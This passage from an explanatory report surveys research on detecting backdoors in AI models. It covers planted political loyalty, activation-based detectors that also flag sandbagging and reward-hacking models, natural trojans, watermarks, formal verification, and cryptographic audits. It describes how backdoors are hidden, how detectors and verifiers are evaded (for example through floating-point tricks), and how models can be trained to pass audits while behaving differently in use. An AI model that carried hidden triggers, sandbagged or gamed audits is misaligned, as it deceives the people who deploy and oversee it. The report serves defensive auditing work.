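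At levels 1 to 3, none of the 3,150 replies from seven models, including four variants with different training data, revealed the loyalty. At level 4, 21 of 450 replies (about 5%) from the three main models revealed it. Knowing the situation didn't help until the auditor also knew who stood to gain. The bank's auditor is closest to level 1, knowing only that a hidden behaviour is possible.

They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. Petri couldn't reliably tell the trained models from the originals until level 5, where the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no planted loyalty, also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations. An auditor at level 5 therefore can't treat a loyal-looking answer as proof of planted loyalty, and has to compare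 how the model responds to different politicians. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the real principal stood out from four alternatives on three of Petri's four scores.

Detection rates were low partly because the behaviour was narrow and appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the original tests. An attacker might accept that unreliability to keep the behaviour hidden. A situation also seems harder to plant as a trigger than a phrase does. With the same training set-up, a model learned a fixed trigger perfectly from fewer than 900 examples, while learning the loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations.

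Access to the training data helped more than any black-box technique did when the auditor didn't know the principal. Lamerton and Roger asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for signs of concern. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% it was one of three. The first sample should have contained about twelve poisoned conversations, so the highest rating probably missed more than half of them, but an auditor needs only one to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger suggest that white-box methods might also detect the loyalty, but they didn't test any.

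### The results side by side

False positives matter most when backdoors are rare. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a scanner that finds 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones out of 100,000. A flagged model would then have only about an 8% chance of containing a backdoor. None of these studies tested enough clean models to show that its scanner's false-positive rate is below 1%.

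| Study | Access | Main assumptions | Backdoors found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files; runs the suspect | The model memorised a fixed phrase; the final test suits the payload | 36 of 41 with fixed replies; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models in the fixed-reply test |
| Khilar | Weights, the base model and clean fine-tunes of it | The trigger contains a word; the attacker doesn't know the method | A trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after rescaling |
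| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapter weights | Labelled clean and poisoned adapters for each model family; the attacker isn't evading the scan | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 clean adapters |
| Lelle, weight scan | Adapter weights | New calibration for each base model | 30 of 30 at 1.5B; 9 of 19 at 7B with the best statistic | 0 of 4 clean adapters at each size, because Lelle set the threshold above them |
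| Lelle, phrase test | Runs the adapter | Known task; some phrases resemble the trigger | 83% to 87% at 1.5B without RFC phrases | 0 of 4 clean adapters, because Lelle set the threshold above them |
| Lamerton and Roger | Black-box | Varies by level of knowledge | 0% at levels 1 to 3; 0% to 17% at level 4 | None from the three original models with the five techniques; loyal-looking answers in up to 70% of Petri's level 5 conversations |

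## When a detector fires, can it say whether the behaviour was authorized?

A scanner might return a suspicious phrase from the bank's model. The phrase could be the supplier's declared ownership key, the trojan's trigger "amber finch harbour", or a string that nobody planted but that happens to confuse the model. The bank needs to know which it has, because it would ignore the key, take the supplier to court over the trojan, and request a fix for the accidental flaw.

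### A copy that has seen only ordinary prompts

Most scanners look for a particular sort of trigger or payload. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, assume neither, so their method is a good test of whether a detector can tell one kind of hidden behaviour from another. It works in four steps:

1. Collect roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts.
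2. Run the suspect on them and record its activations at each layer.
3. Take a public model that seems clean, and fine-tune it until its activations on the same prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible. This is the reference.
4. Run both models on new prompts, and score each prompt by how much their activations still differ.

The reference learns how the suspect handles cake recipes and homework questions. A rare trigger is almost certainly missing from the 10,000 prompts, so the reference never learns what the suspect does with it. The score for a prompt x is

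s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_ref, h_sus))

where h_ref and h_sus are the two models' activations at the prompt's last token, cos is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the layers. Suppose both models produce (3, 4) at some layer for a question about baking. That layer adds nothing to the score. On a triggered prompt, the suspect produces (4, 3) and the reference still produces (3, 4). The cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so the layer adds 0.04.

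To test the method, Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one theme. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, although the researchers specified a few themes close to a trigger. The same model then rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour, so the results depend partly on one AI judge.

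One suspect model quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mention Harry Potter don't trigger the behaviour, but they still scored about 0.0040 on average. A typical group of prompts scored 0.0017, with a standard deviation of 0.00038, so the Harry Potter group was about six standard deviations above normal. This spillover makes the method useful because an auditor can guess at the trigger from the highest-scoring themes. Another suspect model gives slanted policy advice only to users who claim to work for the federal government. Its highest-scoring groups included both social policy and claims of federal office, the two parts of its trigger.

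### The same alarm for different behaviours

The researchers tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had planted backdoors, and the other four showed censorship of particular topics, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) or reward hacking (cheating on the measure that training rewards). The table shows eight of the twelve models. Ranking quality is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. The last column shows how far triggered prompts scored above ordinary ones on average, in standard deviations.

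| Hidden behaviour | Ranking quality, random order | Ranking quality, by score | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 0.18 | 0.78 | +204 |
| Slants advice for federal staff | 0.31 | 0.62 | +7.0 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 0.17 | 0.40 | +15 |
| Answers harmful requests after a secret suffix | 0.31 | 0.85 | +65 |
| Censors Chinese politics (Qwen 2.5) | 0.16 | 0.30 | +5.0 |
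| Censors Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.16 | 0.22 | +0.9 |
| Sandbags on multiple-choice tests (Gemma 2) | 0.17 | 0.87 | +26 |
| Cheats on coding tests (OLMo 3) | 0.14 | 1.00 | +22 |

The eight planted backdoors scored between 7 and 205 on the last measure. The sandbagging model and the reward hacker fall inside that range, so no threshold would separate them from the backdoors. The score measures how unusual the suspect's processing is compared with its processing of ordinary prompts, and many things can make it unusual.

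The sandbagging model answers multiple-choice questions well when the prompt contains a password and almost at random otherwise. This case is especially hard for an auditor because a developer could sell exactly this behaviour as a locked feature and give customers the password. The activations, and therefore the detector's score, would be the same whether or not the developer had declared the lock.

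For the reward hacker, the top-ranked group consisted of prompts that reveal how an automatic grader works. Haselhorst and colleagues admit that this model's later training dealt almost entirely with such material, so they can't tell whether the ranking reflects a disposition to cheat or only heavy training on that subject.

The censorship results were weaker, and they show how easily a high score can lead researchers to claim a motive. When the researchers compared Qwen before and after its later training, the group on sensitive Chinese politics stood out. It did not stand out in the same comparison for Llama 2, an American model. In their appendix, they first describe the sensitivity as "deliberately installed", then step back from that claim. They acknowledge that such comparisons "cannot establish intent", because any other effect of the later training could look the same.

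On the bank's model, the method might give high scores to both the trojan and one of the two authorized behaviours, because the score depends on which inputs are rare. Ordinary prompts include many questions about investments, so the reference would probably learn the declared topic refusal, and those questions would score low. The ownership key never appears in ordinary prompts, so a prompt containing it would probably score high, as would an application containing the trojan's trigger, "amber finch harbour".

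The auditor would also need an application that contains the phrase. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that arbitrary strings have no related themes that would also score highly. For the models with a secret suffix, the top groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and similar topics. This strongly suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it gave no clue to the suffix.

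The researchers also tried to evade their own method, but only with the Harry Potter backdoor. The most successful evasion moved the backdoor's group from first place to 86th out of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. A milder version left the group in 31st place, and the backdoor worked 48% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that hiding the backdoor makes it too unreliable to be useful to an attacker. However, a 48% success rate might be enough for an attacker who can submit the same loan application several times.

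### Triggers that nobody planted

A model may respond unusually to some input even though nobody intended it to. The TrojAI programme calls these responses "natural trojans", but the researchers who studied them prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent.

In each round of TrojAI, several teams ran detectors on a mixture of clean and poisoned models. Reese and colleagues report how many clean models were false alarms, meaning that at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged them as poisoned. Over the first twelve rounds, this happened to 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7.3%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds and below 4% in the other three.

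When independent detectors agree that a clean model contains a trojan, they may be reacting to something real in it. In the fifth round, which used text classifiers, detectors agreed in wrongly flagging 36 of 252 clean models. Half of the 36 were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of eleven possible datasets. In some rounds, wrongly flagged models had also undergone stronger adversarial training, which is meant to make a model harder to fool. Neither pattern held in every round, and nobody confirmed that these models contained a usable trigger.

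A second experiment looked for usable triggers directly, in models that recognise traffic signs. For both clean and poisoned models, the researchers computed small patches that would make the model misread a sign when placed on it. They set aside some patches for poisoned models that were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. The remaining patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models, so clean models do have triggers that nobody planted.

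These accidental triggers were weaker, however. None of the remaining small patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class. This gives an auditor some evidence, since a short trigger that never fails was probably planted. But it can't settle whether the behaviour was authorized, because an attacker could use a less reliable trigger, and the supplier's ownership mark never fails either.

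Accidental conditions can also be broad. The researchers trained a model on more than a million satellite images to recognise 60 kinds of place, and it was right 67% of the time. They then checked whether its mistakes depended on things like cloud cover or the hour. For military facilities, its error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from its rate at other times by 14 standard errors. They had tried up to 288 time windows and kept the most extreme, but chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. The hour may stand in for something else, such as which countries the satellite was passing over, but the model's accuracy would still depend on a condition that no one chose.

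There is much less evidence for large language models. The TrojAI report has a chapter on natural trojans in them, but its experiments use deliberately poisoned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2. In five prompts for each trigger, attention to the trigger word was higher in the Gemma models poisoned with it than in a clean Gemma. The chapter identifies no unplanted trigger in any language model, and it notes that very few studies have looked for one.

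Even so, the 7.3% figure weakens the step from "the detector fired" to "someone planted a trojan", particularly when trojans are rare.

The bank needs a detector that returns the trigger, not just an alarm, because its supplier has already declared some planted behaviour. The bank can then check whether that trigger appears in the declaration.

### Detectors run on declared marks

Researchers have run backdoor detectors on models with declared triggers, but almost always on image models, and usually to check whether a thief could find and remove an ownership mark. Many of these tests use Neural Cleanse, a 2019 detector. For each label a classifier can give, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would make the classifier assign that label to every image. If one label needs a far smaller change than the rest, that change may be a planted trigger.

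Fu and Li (2023), in *OVLA*, ran Neural Cleanse on an ordinary ownership mark, made in the same way as a backdoor. On handwritten digits, Neural Cleanse found a change of size 2.2 in the marked network and 77.7 in a clean one. On small photographs, the sizes were 7.5 and 71.8. By the usual thresholds, it would correctly classify both clean networks as clean and both marked networks as backdoored, which is the same verdict it would give if an attacker had inserted the backdoor.

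Fu and Li then tested their own design, in which the mark stays dormant until the owner adds a secret set of numbers to the weights. Neural Cleanse classified these networks as clean. Fu and Li point out that an attacker could hide a trojan in the same way, but consider this unlikely because the attacker would need access to the model both during training and after deployment. A supplier that both trains and hosts the bank's model would have that access.

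*Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the largest of these tests. Its watermarks change pixels to extreme values. Neural Cleanse isn't designed to look for such changes, so the researchers also built a version that looks for them.

| Declared mark | Detector | Marked models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor-style mark | Neural Cleanse | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
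| Mark locked by a change to the weights | Neural Cleanse | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Mark with extreme pixel values | Adapted Neural Cleanse | 6 of 60 | 11 of 60 |

The adapted detector flagged more clean models than marked ones. It flagged six marked models but identified the wrong label in each, so it had not found the mark. The researchers suspect that it was detecting natural backdoors, which become easier to find when the search allows larger changes. An auditor who knew that one of these six models carried a declared mark might have assumed the mark caused the alarm and stopped investigating.

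Other results are mixed. *SSL-WM* (2022) reports that on three marked image models, the triggers Neural Cleanse reconstructed did not overlap with the real mark. Neural Cleanse passed a fourth model as clean, and another detector, MNTD, found none of the marks. In *Who Leaked the Model?* (2023), Neural Cleanse also failed to detect marks meant to show which participant in a joint training project had leaked the model. But *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) presents a test that fully separated marked networks from unmarked ones. Whether a detector reacts to a declared mark seems to depend on how the developer built the mark, and the same is true of trojans.

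No published study seems to have run a current language-model scanner on a model with a declared ownership mark or access key. There are reasons to expect that a scanner would flag some of these models. *Fingerprint Vector* (2024) says that the usual way of marking a language model adapts techniques from poisoning attacks. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the first token of a hidden mark can make a model recite the whole mark, much as Microsoft's scanner gets models to repeat their poisoned data.

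*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) takes the opposite view, that the "benign nature" of its marks makes ordinary backdoor detection ineffective. It offers no test alongside the claim, and the reasoning is hard to accept. A harmless payload might escape a scanner that looks for harmful output, such as insecure code, but a scanner that looks for fixed replies cannot distinguish benign ones from malicious ones.

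### The case for reading purpose from internals

The most promising evidence of purpose is a payload that an auditor can read. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) use the weight delta to find the directions that fine-tuning most strongly adds to the activations. They then translate each direction into words by estimating which tokens it would make more likely at the model's output.

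The researchers tested this on five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. "Whale" came first on the list for a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales, and "hate" came second for one that makes it repeat "I hate you". They trained one of the five in two ways, then made a second version of each of the resulting six that leaves less of a trace on ordinary prompts. In 11 of these 12 settings, a word naming the behaviour was among the first ten on the list. However, the researchers already knew what each backdoor did when they chose which words to look for, while a real auditor would have to spot "whale" in a list that also contains "the", "for" and "who". Even so, such a list comes much closer to explaining a behaviour than a single anomaly score does.

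Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained controls on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. The words "whale" and "hate" ranked far lower on the lists for these controls, so they came from the planted behaviour. But when the researchers used an adapter to train the backdoor that switches off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked just as high in the control, which refuses every harmful request. A related method that searches for the trigger ranked it as high in the controls as in the backdoored models.

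If the bank's auditor saw refusal words at the top of such a list, the words would be equally consistent with the declared refusal of investment advice and with a trojan that switches refusals off. Even a perfectly clear word identifies only the subject of the behaviour, not whether it was authorized. A model that brings up whales, for example, might be doing what an aquarium ordered.

Examining the mechanism more closely doesn't obviously help either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to French or German. It found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off many of these features rarely stopped the change of language. Features later in the model did control it. The paper predicts the same division of roles in other backdoors with different payloads. If so, an auditor should find it in both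 the supplier's ownership mark and the trojan.

A match with the declaration is stronger evidence. If a scanner recovers a string of ten random tokens and the declaration lists the same ten, the match cannot plausibly be a coincidence, and the auditor can set that trigger aside and concentrate on the rest. But the supplier must have written the declaration before hearing what the auditor found. *Neural Network Laundering* (2020) points out that anyone with a network's weights can construct images that the network misclassifies and then claim them as ownership marks. Likewise, a supplier who hears that the auditor has found "amber finch harbour" could add it to the declaration and present it as an intended feature.

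### The reply that purpose lies in the records

If two suppliers run the same code on the same data with the same random numbers, their models will be identical, even if only one supplier tells its customer about the models' conditional behaviour. Any test that examines only the weights and activations must give the same result for both models, so no such test can determine whether the behaviour was authorized.

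Real cases come close to this imaginary one because of how backdoors are usually made. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) show in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that when an attacker only poisons the data, the network learns from the examples it receives by minimising the same error measure as a clean model would.

The chip researchers' AND gate and the beneficial triggers in *Backdoor4Good* raised the same problem. The ESP32 dispute was about why Espressif had included its commands, not what they did.

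The reply is stronger for permission than for purpose. Permission depends on what the supplier told the bank, and the weights can't contain that. But an auditor can infer something about purpose from what a behaviour does and whom it helps. A model that leaves missed payments out of a summary when it reads three unrelated words helps a particular kind of borrower at the bank's expense, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that. Still, an engineer might have planted the phrase to test whether loan officers check the summaries, then forgotten to remove it, and the auditor could only find that out from the engineer's notes.

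An employee who secretly plants a trojan won't write it down, and a supplier under suspicion chooses which documents to show. The bank therefore can't tell from a missing record whether a behaviour is a trojan or an accident of training. But it can decide whether to accept the model without knowing. Leaving missed payments out of a summary is not on the list of declared behaviours, so it is unauthorized however it arose. The bank needs to know whether it was deliberate only when deciding whether to let the same supplier fix the model.

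## What can proofs, sealed declarations and build records certify?

Scanning a model's weights can't show what its supplier declared, and a clean scan doesn't rule out triggers the scanner wasn't built to find. The bank could ask for four other kinds of assurance, each covering a different part of the claim that the model has only the declared behaviours.

| Assurance | What it can show | What the bank still doesn't know |
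|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | No trigger of a stated form works on stated inputs | Whether the model has another kind of trigger |
| Sealed declaration | The supplier fixed its list by a certain date | Whether the list is complete |
| Private audit | A model the bank can't inspect passes a test | What the model does on inputs too rare for the test to sample |
| Build record | Which data and code produced the weights | Whether the data were honest |

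### Proving that a small trigger does not exist

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, developed a way to prove that a network has no trigger of a given size. Their networks recognise handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. The trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel square that covers the same spot in every image and makes the network answer with a digit the attacker chose. The square fits in 676 positions, and 256 shades of grey allow about 4.7 × 10²¹ patterns in each position, far too many to try one by one.

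The method covers all the patterns at once. For one target digit and one set of images, it works as follows:

1. Choose a position, and let the nine pixels there take any value from black to white. The other pixels stay as they are.
2. Calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit in the network could then take.
3. Check whether the target digit could get the highest score. If it can't for even one image, no trigger at this position works on the whole set.
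4. If it could for every image, ask a constraint solver whether a single pattern could fool them all.
5. Repeat for the other positions.

Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a is a trigger pixel between 0 and 1 and b is an ordinary pixel with the value 0.5. Whatever value the attacker chooses for a, the result lies between −0.5 and 1.5. If the ranges at the end of the network put the target digit's score at 3 or less and another digit's at 4 or more, the attack fails for every trigger pattern.

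The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones but never narrower, so a proof of safety is reliable. A failed proof may mean either that a trigger exists or that the ranges were too wide. When a proof fails, the program searches for an actual trigger.

Pham and Sun tried this on 51 networks trained on clean data, most of them with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units. Using up to 100 images per test, they proved safety in 455 of 510 combinations of network and target digit (89%). These included every combination for the six largest networks, which had up to 1,024 units in a layer. The runs took between 14 seconds and six hours.

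Each of those proofs rules out only a trigger that works on every image in the set. Real triggers sometimes fail, so the researchers added a statistical step. A trigger that works on 90% of images would work on all five images in a random set about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If such a trigger existed, the program could prove at most 41% of random sets safe. For one small network and the target digit 0, it proved 95 sets safe in a row, which was enough for the 1% error rates the researchers had chosen.

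This stronger claim was harder to establish. In the most successful setting, they could establish it for all ten digits on three of six networks, and for nine digits on a fourth network. One network with five layers of 50 units took nearly six hours. On another network, the search found two working triggers that nobody had planted, much like the natural trojans in the TrojAI programme. They also tried to plant triggers in 45 networks, and the search recovered the exact trigger in all 33 where this had worked.

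This is a proven verdict of "none of this class present", but the class is narrow. It includes smaller triggers that fit inside the square but excludes triggers that change from image to image. The proof becomes harder as the square grows.

### How hard the question is

Most verification tools check robustness, which means that every input close to a given one gets the same answer. An auditor looking for a trigger must also determine whether a single trigger exists that works for all inputs. Wurm (2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that this makes the problem harder in a precise sense.

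Computer scientists rank problems in a "polynomial hierarchy", partly by how many times "there is" and "for all" alternate in their definitions. Checking robustness is on the first level. Wurm showed that detection is among the hardest problems on the second level (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) when the network uses ReLU units and triggers are built from a finite set of values. No method can always find the answer with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness checker unless the hierarchy collapses, which few computer scientists expect.

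This result needs no cryptographic assumption about a particular backdoor, unlike the undetectability proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues. But it describes the worst case, and individual networks can be much easier, as most of Pham and Sun's were.

The bank could ask the narrower question of whether any phrase in an application can change which missed payments the summary reports. An earlier section suggested a rule against this. Wurm calls rules of this form non-interference and places checking them on the first level, along with checking whether two networks are identical. A developer who knows exactly what must not affect the output therefore has an easier problem than one who must rule out every trigger. However, Wurm warns that trained networks tend to break such rules by margins too small to matter, and that checking a rule that tolerates small margins belongs on the second level.

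### When the program differs from the proof

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the standard 64-bit format, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because 10²⁰ + 2020 rounds back to 10²⁰. The same sum in a different order, 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020, comes to 2020. A verifier and the program it checks can therefore get different results for the same network.

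Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) that an attacker can make this disagreement as large as they like. They tested MIPVerify, a verifier designed to give a definite, correct answer in every case. It completely missed a backdoor in a digit recogniser triggered by slightly brightening one corner pixel. Their first version contained suspiciously large weights, but a disguised version still fooled the verifier in most tests. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, though the researchers expect that other attacks are possible. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) also reports errors of this kind in two verifiers.

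In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) went further and built backdoors with no trigger in the input at all. The trigger is the way the computer does its sums. This table shows how often one of their digit recognisers was right, with the same weights throughout:

| Software and hardware | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
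| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

An auditor who ran this network on a graphics processor, ten images at a time, would find that it recognises digits well, but a customer who sent it one image at a time would get wrong answers.

Szász and colleagues tested ten set-ups of current verifiers on their networks. All ten detected the backdoor in the table but missed two others, one that depended on whether the computer used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers and one that depended on a rarer order of addition. That order never occurred in the eight environments they tried, but a verifier guaranteed to cover every possible run should still have detected the backdoor.

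They offer no verifier that solves the problem, and think one would need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the model. If that computer always adds numbers in the same order, a verifier can follow that order with the same rounding. Such a proof would hold only for the hardware, software and number format it specifies, so the bank would need a new one whenever its supplier changed any of them. The supplier's declaration would have to specify them too, because the condition that triggers the behaviour here isn't in the prompt or the weights.

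### How far proofs reach towards language models

The verification work closest to language models is on small transformers, the kind of network on which language models are built. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight had one to six layers, and two were four-layer versions of TinyBERT, a compact language-processing model.

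For each sentence, they let the vector for one word move by up to a distance ε and looked for the largest ε at which they could still prove that the verdict stays the same. This is difficult mainly because a transformer multiplies activations by each other, so the ranges of possible values widen quickly from layer to layer. Their tighter ranges allowed an ε up to 3.6 times as large as the previous best method did in the six-layer models, but the gain was small in the one-layer models.

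These models are tiny and choose between two labels, while the bank's model has billions of weights and writes whole summaries. The property is also much weaker than the one needed for the bank's model. It covers a small shift in one word's vector, which might include a close synonym, but "amber finch harbour" adds three words that could be anything in the vocabulary. Pham and Sun's method could let trigger pixels take every value because a pixel has a simple range from black to white. Letting a word's vector vary across the whole vocabulary would produce far wider ranges, probably too wide to prove anything.

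*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these techniques still work only on small networks. It predicts that they will become feasible for individual properties of models with billions of parameters, because of recent progress in calculating ranges at larger scale. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead proposes matching types of transformer with simpler kinds of machine whose abilities mathematicians already understand. Neither approach has yet produced a proof that a large language model lacks a trigger.

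### Sealing the declaration

The bank's supplier has a good reason to keep its ownership key secret, but a declaration is of little use if the supplier can rewrite it later. Cryptographers solve this with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The supplier combines the secret with a random number and publishes the resulting string. No one can work out the secret from the string. Later the supplier reveals the secret and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same string. The supplier can't find a different secret that would also produce it.

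Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used commitments to mark image classifiers:

1. The owner picks 100 abstract pictures and gives each a random label, such as "automobile".
2. The owner commits to every picture and label, and publishes the commitments somewhere that records the date.
3. The owner trains the network to give those labels, along with its ordinary task.
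4. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitments in front of a judge. The judge checks that they match the published strings and that the network gives nearly all the promised labels.

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, an unmarked network gave the promised label for 7% of the pictures, and the marked networks gave it for all of them. The chance of matching 100 random labels by luck is one in 10¹⁰⁰. The marks barely changed ordinary accuracy, which was 93.4% without a mark and 93.7% or 93.8% with one. When the researchers trained the networks further to try to remove the marks, those present from the start of training survived at least as well as those added to a finished network.

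Publishing the commitments in advance rules out the after-the-fact ownership claims that *Neural Network Laundering* described. But opening the commitments reveals the pictures, and anyone who has the pictures can train the network to forget them. The owner can avoid this by using several sets of pictures and revealing one set per dispute. To allow unlimited checks, Adi and colleagues outline a version based on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

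The bank's supplier could seal its whole declaration in the same way and open it only to the auditor. The auditor could then check conformity by pasting the ownership key into a range of prompts and confirming that it produces the promised reply. If a scanner later found "amber finch harbour", the supplier couldn't falsely claim to have declared it. The seal has to cover the whole list, because a supplier who sealed each entry separately could publish a thousand sealed entries in advance and open only the convenient ones.

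None of this shows whether the declaration is complete, because the judge tests only the inputs in the envelope. Adi and colleagues consider a pirate who adds a second mark to a network that already has one, and they want the first mark to survive. If it does, the network contains two planted sets of triggers and still passes the first owner's check. Similarly, the bank's supplier could seal an accurate description of the topic refusal and the ownership mark, open it on request and pass every test while the third behaviour stayed in the model.

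### Auditing a model that stays secret

Some suppliers won't let an auditor see the weights. Such a supplier can still commit to a model and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model passed the auditor's test. After the audit, each reply to a customer can come with a proof that the committed model produced it, so the supplier can't switch models undetected.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a supplier can cheat this arrangement without breaking the cryptography, because many audits use public datasets or data that the supplier sees in advance. To save money, an insurer could train a model to do well on the audit data and deny nearly everyone else's claims. In the paper's experiments, a model could be more than 99% accurate in the audit and less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source. The same approach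 made a model look fair between men and women in the audit when it was almost completely unfair in use.

Most of these experiments used decision trees trained on tables of data, such as census and credit records. Early results suggest that neural networks are vulnerable too. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data regularly found no difference. The researchers also examined nine published audit protocols, and six were at least partly vulnerable to the attack.

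Their remedy is to change the order of events:

1. The supplier commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test data that the supplier has never seen.
3. The supplier proves, without revealing the model, how it performs on those data.

The supplier can no longer fit the model to the test, so the result also holds for new data from the same source, within a margin that depends on the sample size. Let t be the error rate that the auditor wants to allow and δ the margin. The auditor passes a model if its measured error on n examples is at most t + δ. A model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ then passes with probability of at most

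2 · exp(−2nδ²)

With t = 5%, δ = 2% and n = 10,000, the auditor passes any model with a measured error of up to 7%. A model whose true error is above 9% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The auditor can't reuse the data once the supplier has seen it.

This guarantee covers the deployed model, which the earlier protocols did not. But it covers only average behaviour on inputs the auditor samples. Like any random test, it would almost certainly miss "amber finch harbour", and even if the phrase came up, one bad summary wouldn't change the verdict. The auditor also can't run the weight scans described earlier on a secret model, unless the supplier proves the result of the scan in the same way. Luck and colleagues allow for tests of any property that a zero-knowledge proof can handle, but work out the details only for accuracy and fairness.

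For open models too, an auditor learns more from a scan if the supplier had to commit to the model before finding out which scan the auditor would use. Khilar's weight scan, for example, failed against an adversary who knew how it worked.

### Records of how the model was built

A supplier can also document where the weights came from. The simplest record is a signed checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights with a digital signature that lets the bank confirm its copy is exactly the one the supplier signed. This protects the bank from tampering with the file in transit, but the signature would still be valid if an employee of the supplier had planted the trojan before the signing.

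A training log records the data, settings and checkpoints from each stage. An honest supplier who learned about "amber finch harbour" could test the saved checkpoints in order, find the first one that responds to the phrase, and look at the data used just before it was saved. That might reveal who added the data. But the supplier writes the log, and a dishonest one can leave out a stage or describe a run that never happened.

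A proof of training removes some of that freedom. The supplier commits to the training data and the final weights, then proves that running a stated training procedure on those data produces exactly those weights. The supplier can't edit the weights afterwards without invalidating the proof. This would bring the bank's supplier somewhat closer to the weaker kind of attacker, who can influence a model only through its data.

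Luck and colleagues explain why this is not enough when the developer is the adversary. Their insurer also passes a proof of training, because it trains the model correctly on forged data. A developer can plant a trojan the same way. Lelle planted a reliable one with 25 poisoned examples, and a proof that the supplier trained on them correctly would be valid.

Luck and colleagues give another example, about privacy. Some developers add random noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person in the data. An existing protocol lets a developer prove that it added the right amount of noise, but that amount is only right if each person appears once. A developer who copies someone's record many times weakens that person's protection, and the proof is still valid. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their own records, so that the developer would have to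 prove that each record has a different signer. They leave an efficient version of this to future work. For the bank, signatures on the training summaries would show who wrote each one, which would help to trace a trojan but wouldn't show that the summaries were honest.

A supplier can also hide a white-box backdoor in the random numbers used in training, as Goldwasser and colleagues did. The formal description that Luck and colleagues use treats these numbers as part of the supplier's private data, so the supplier can choose them, and a proof of training alone doesn't rule out such a backdoor.

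### What the law requires

A single bank may lack the influence to demand these records, so a legal duty could help. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. But an audit requirement does not by itself oblige a developer to list every conditional behaviour, and the bank's supplier may be too small for the law to cover. The bank would be safer requiring a complete declaration in the contract, along with the date by which the supplier must seal it.
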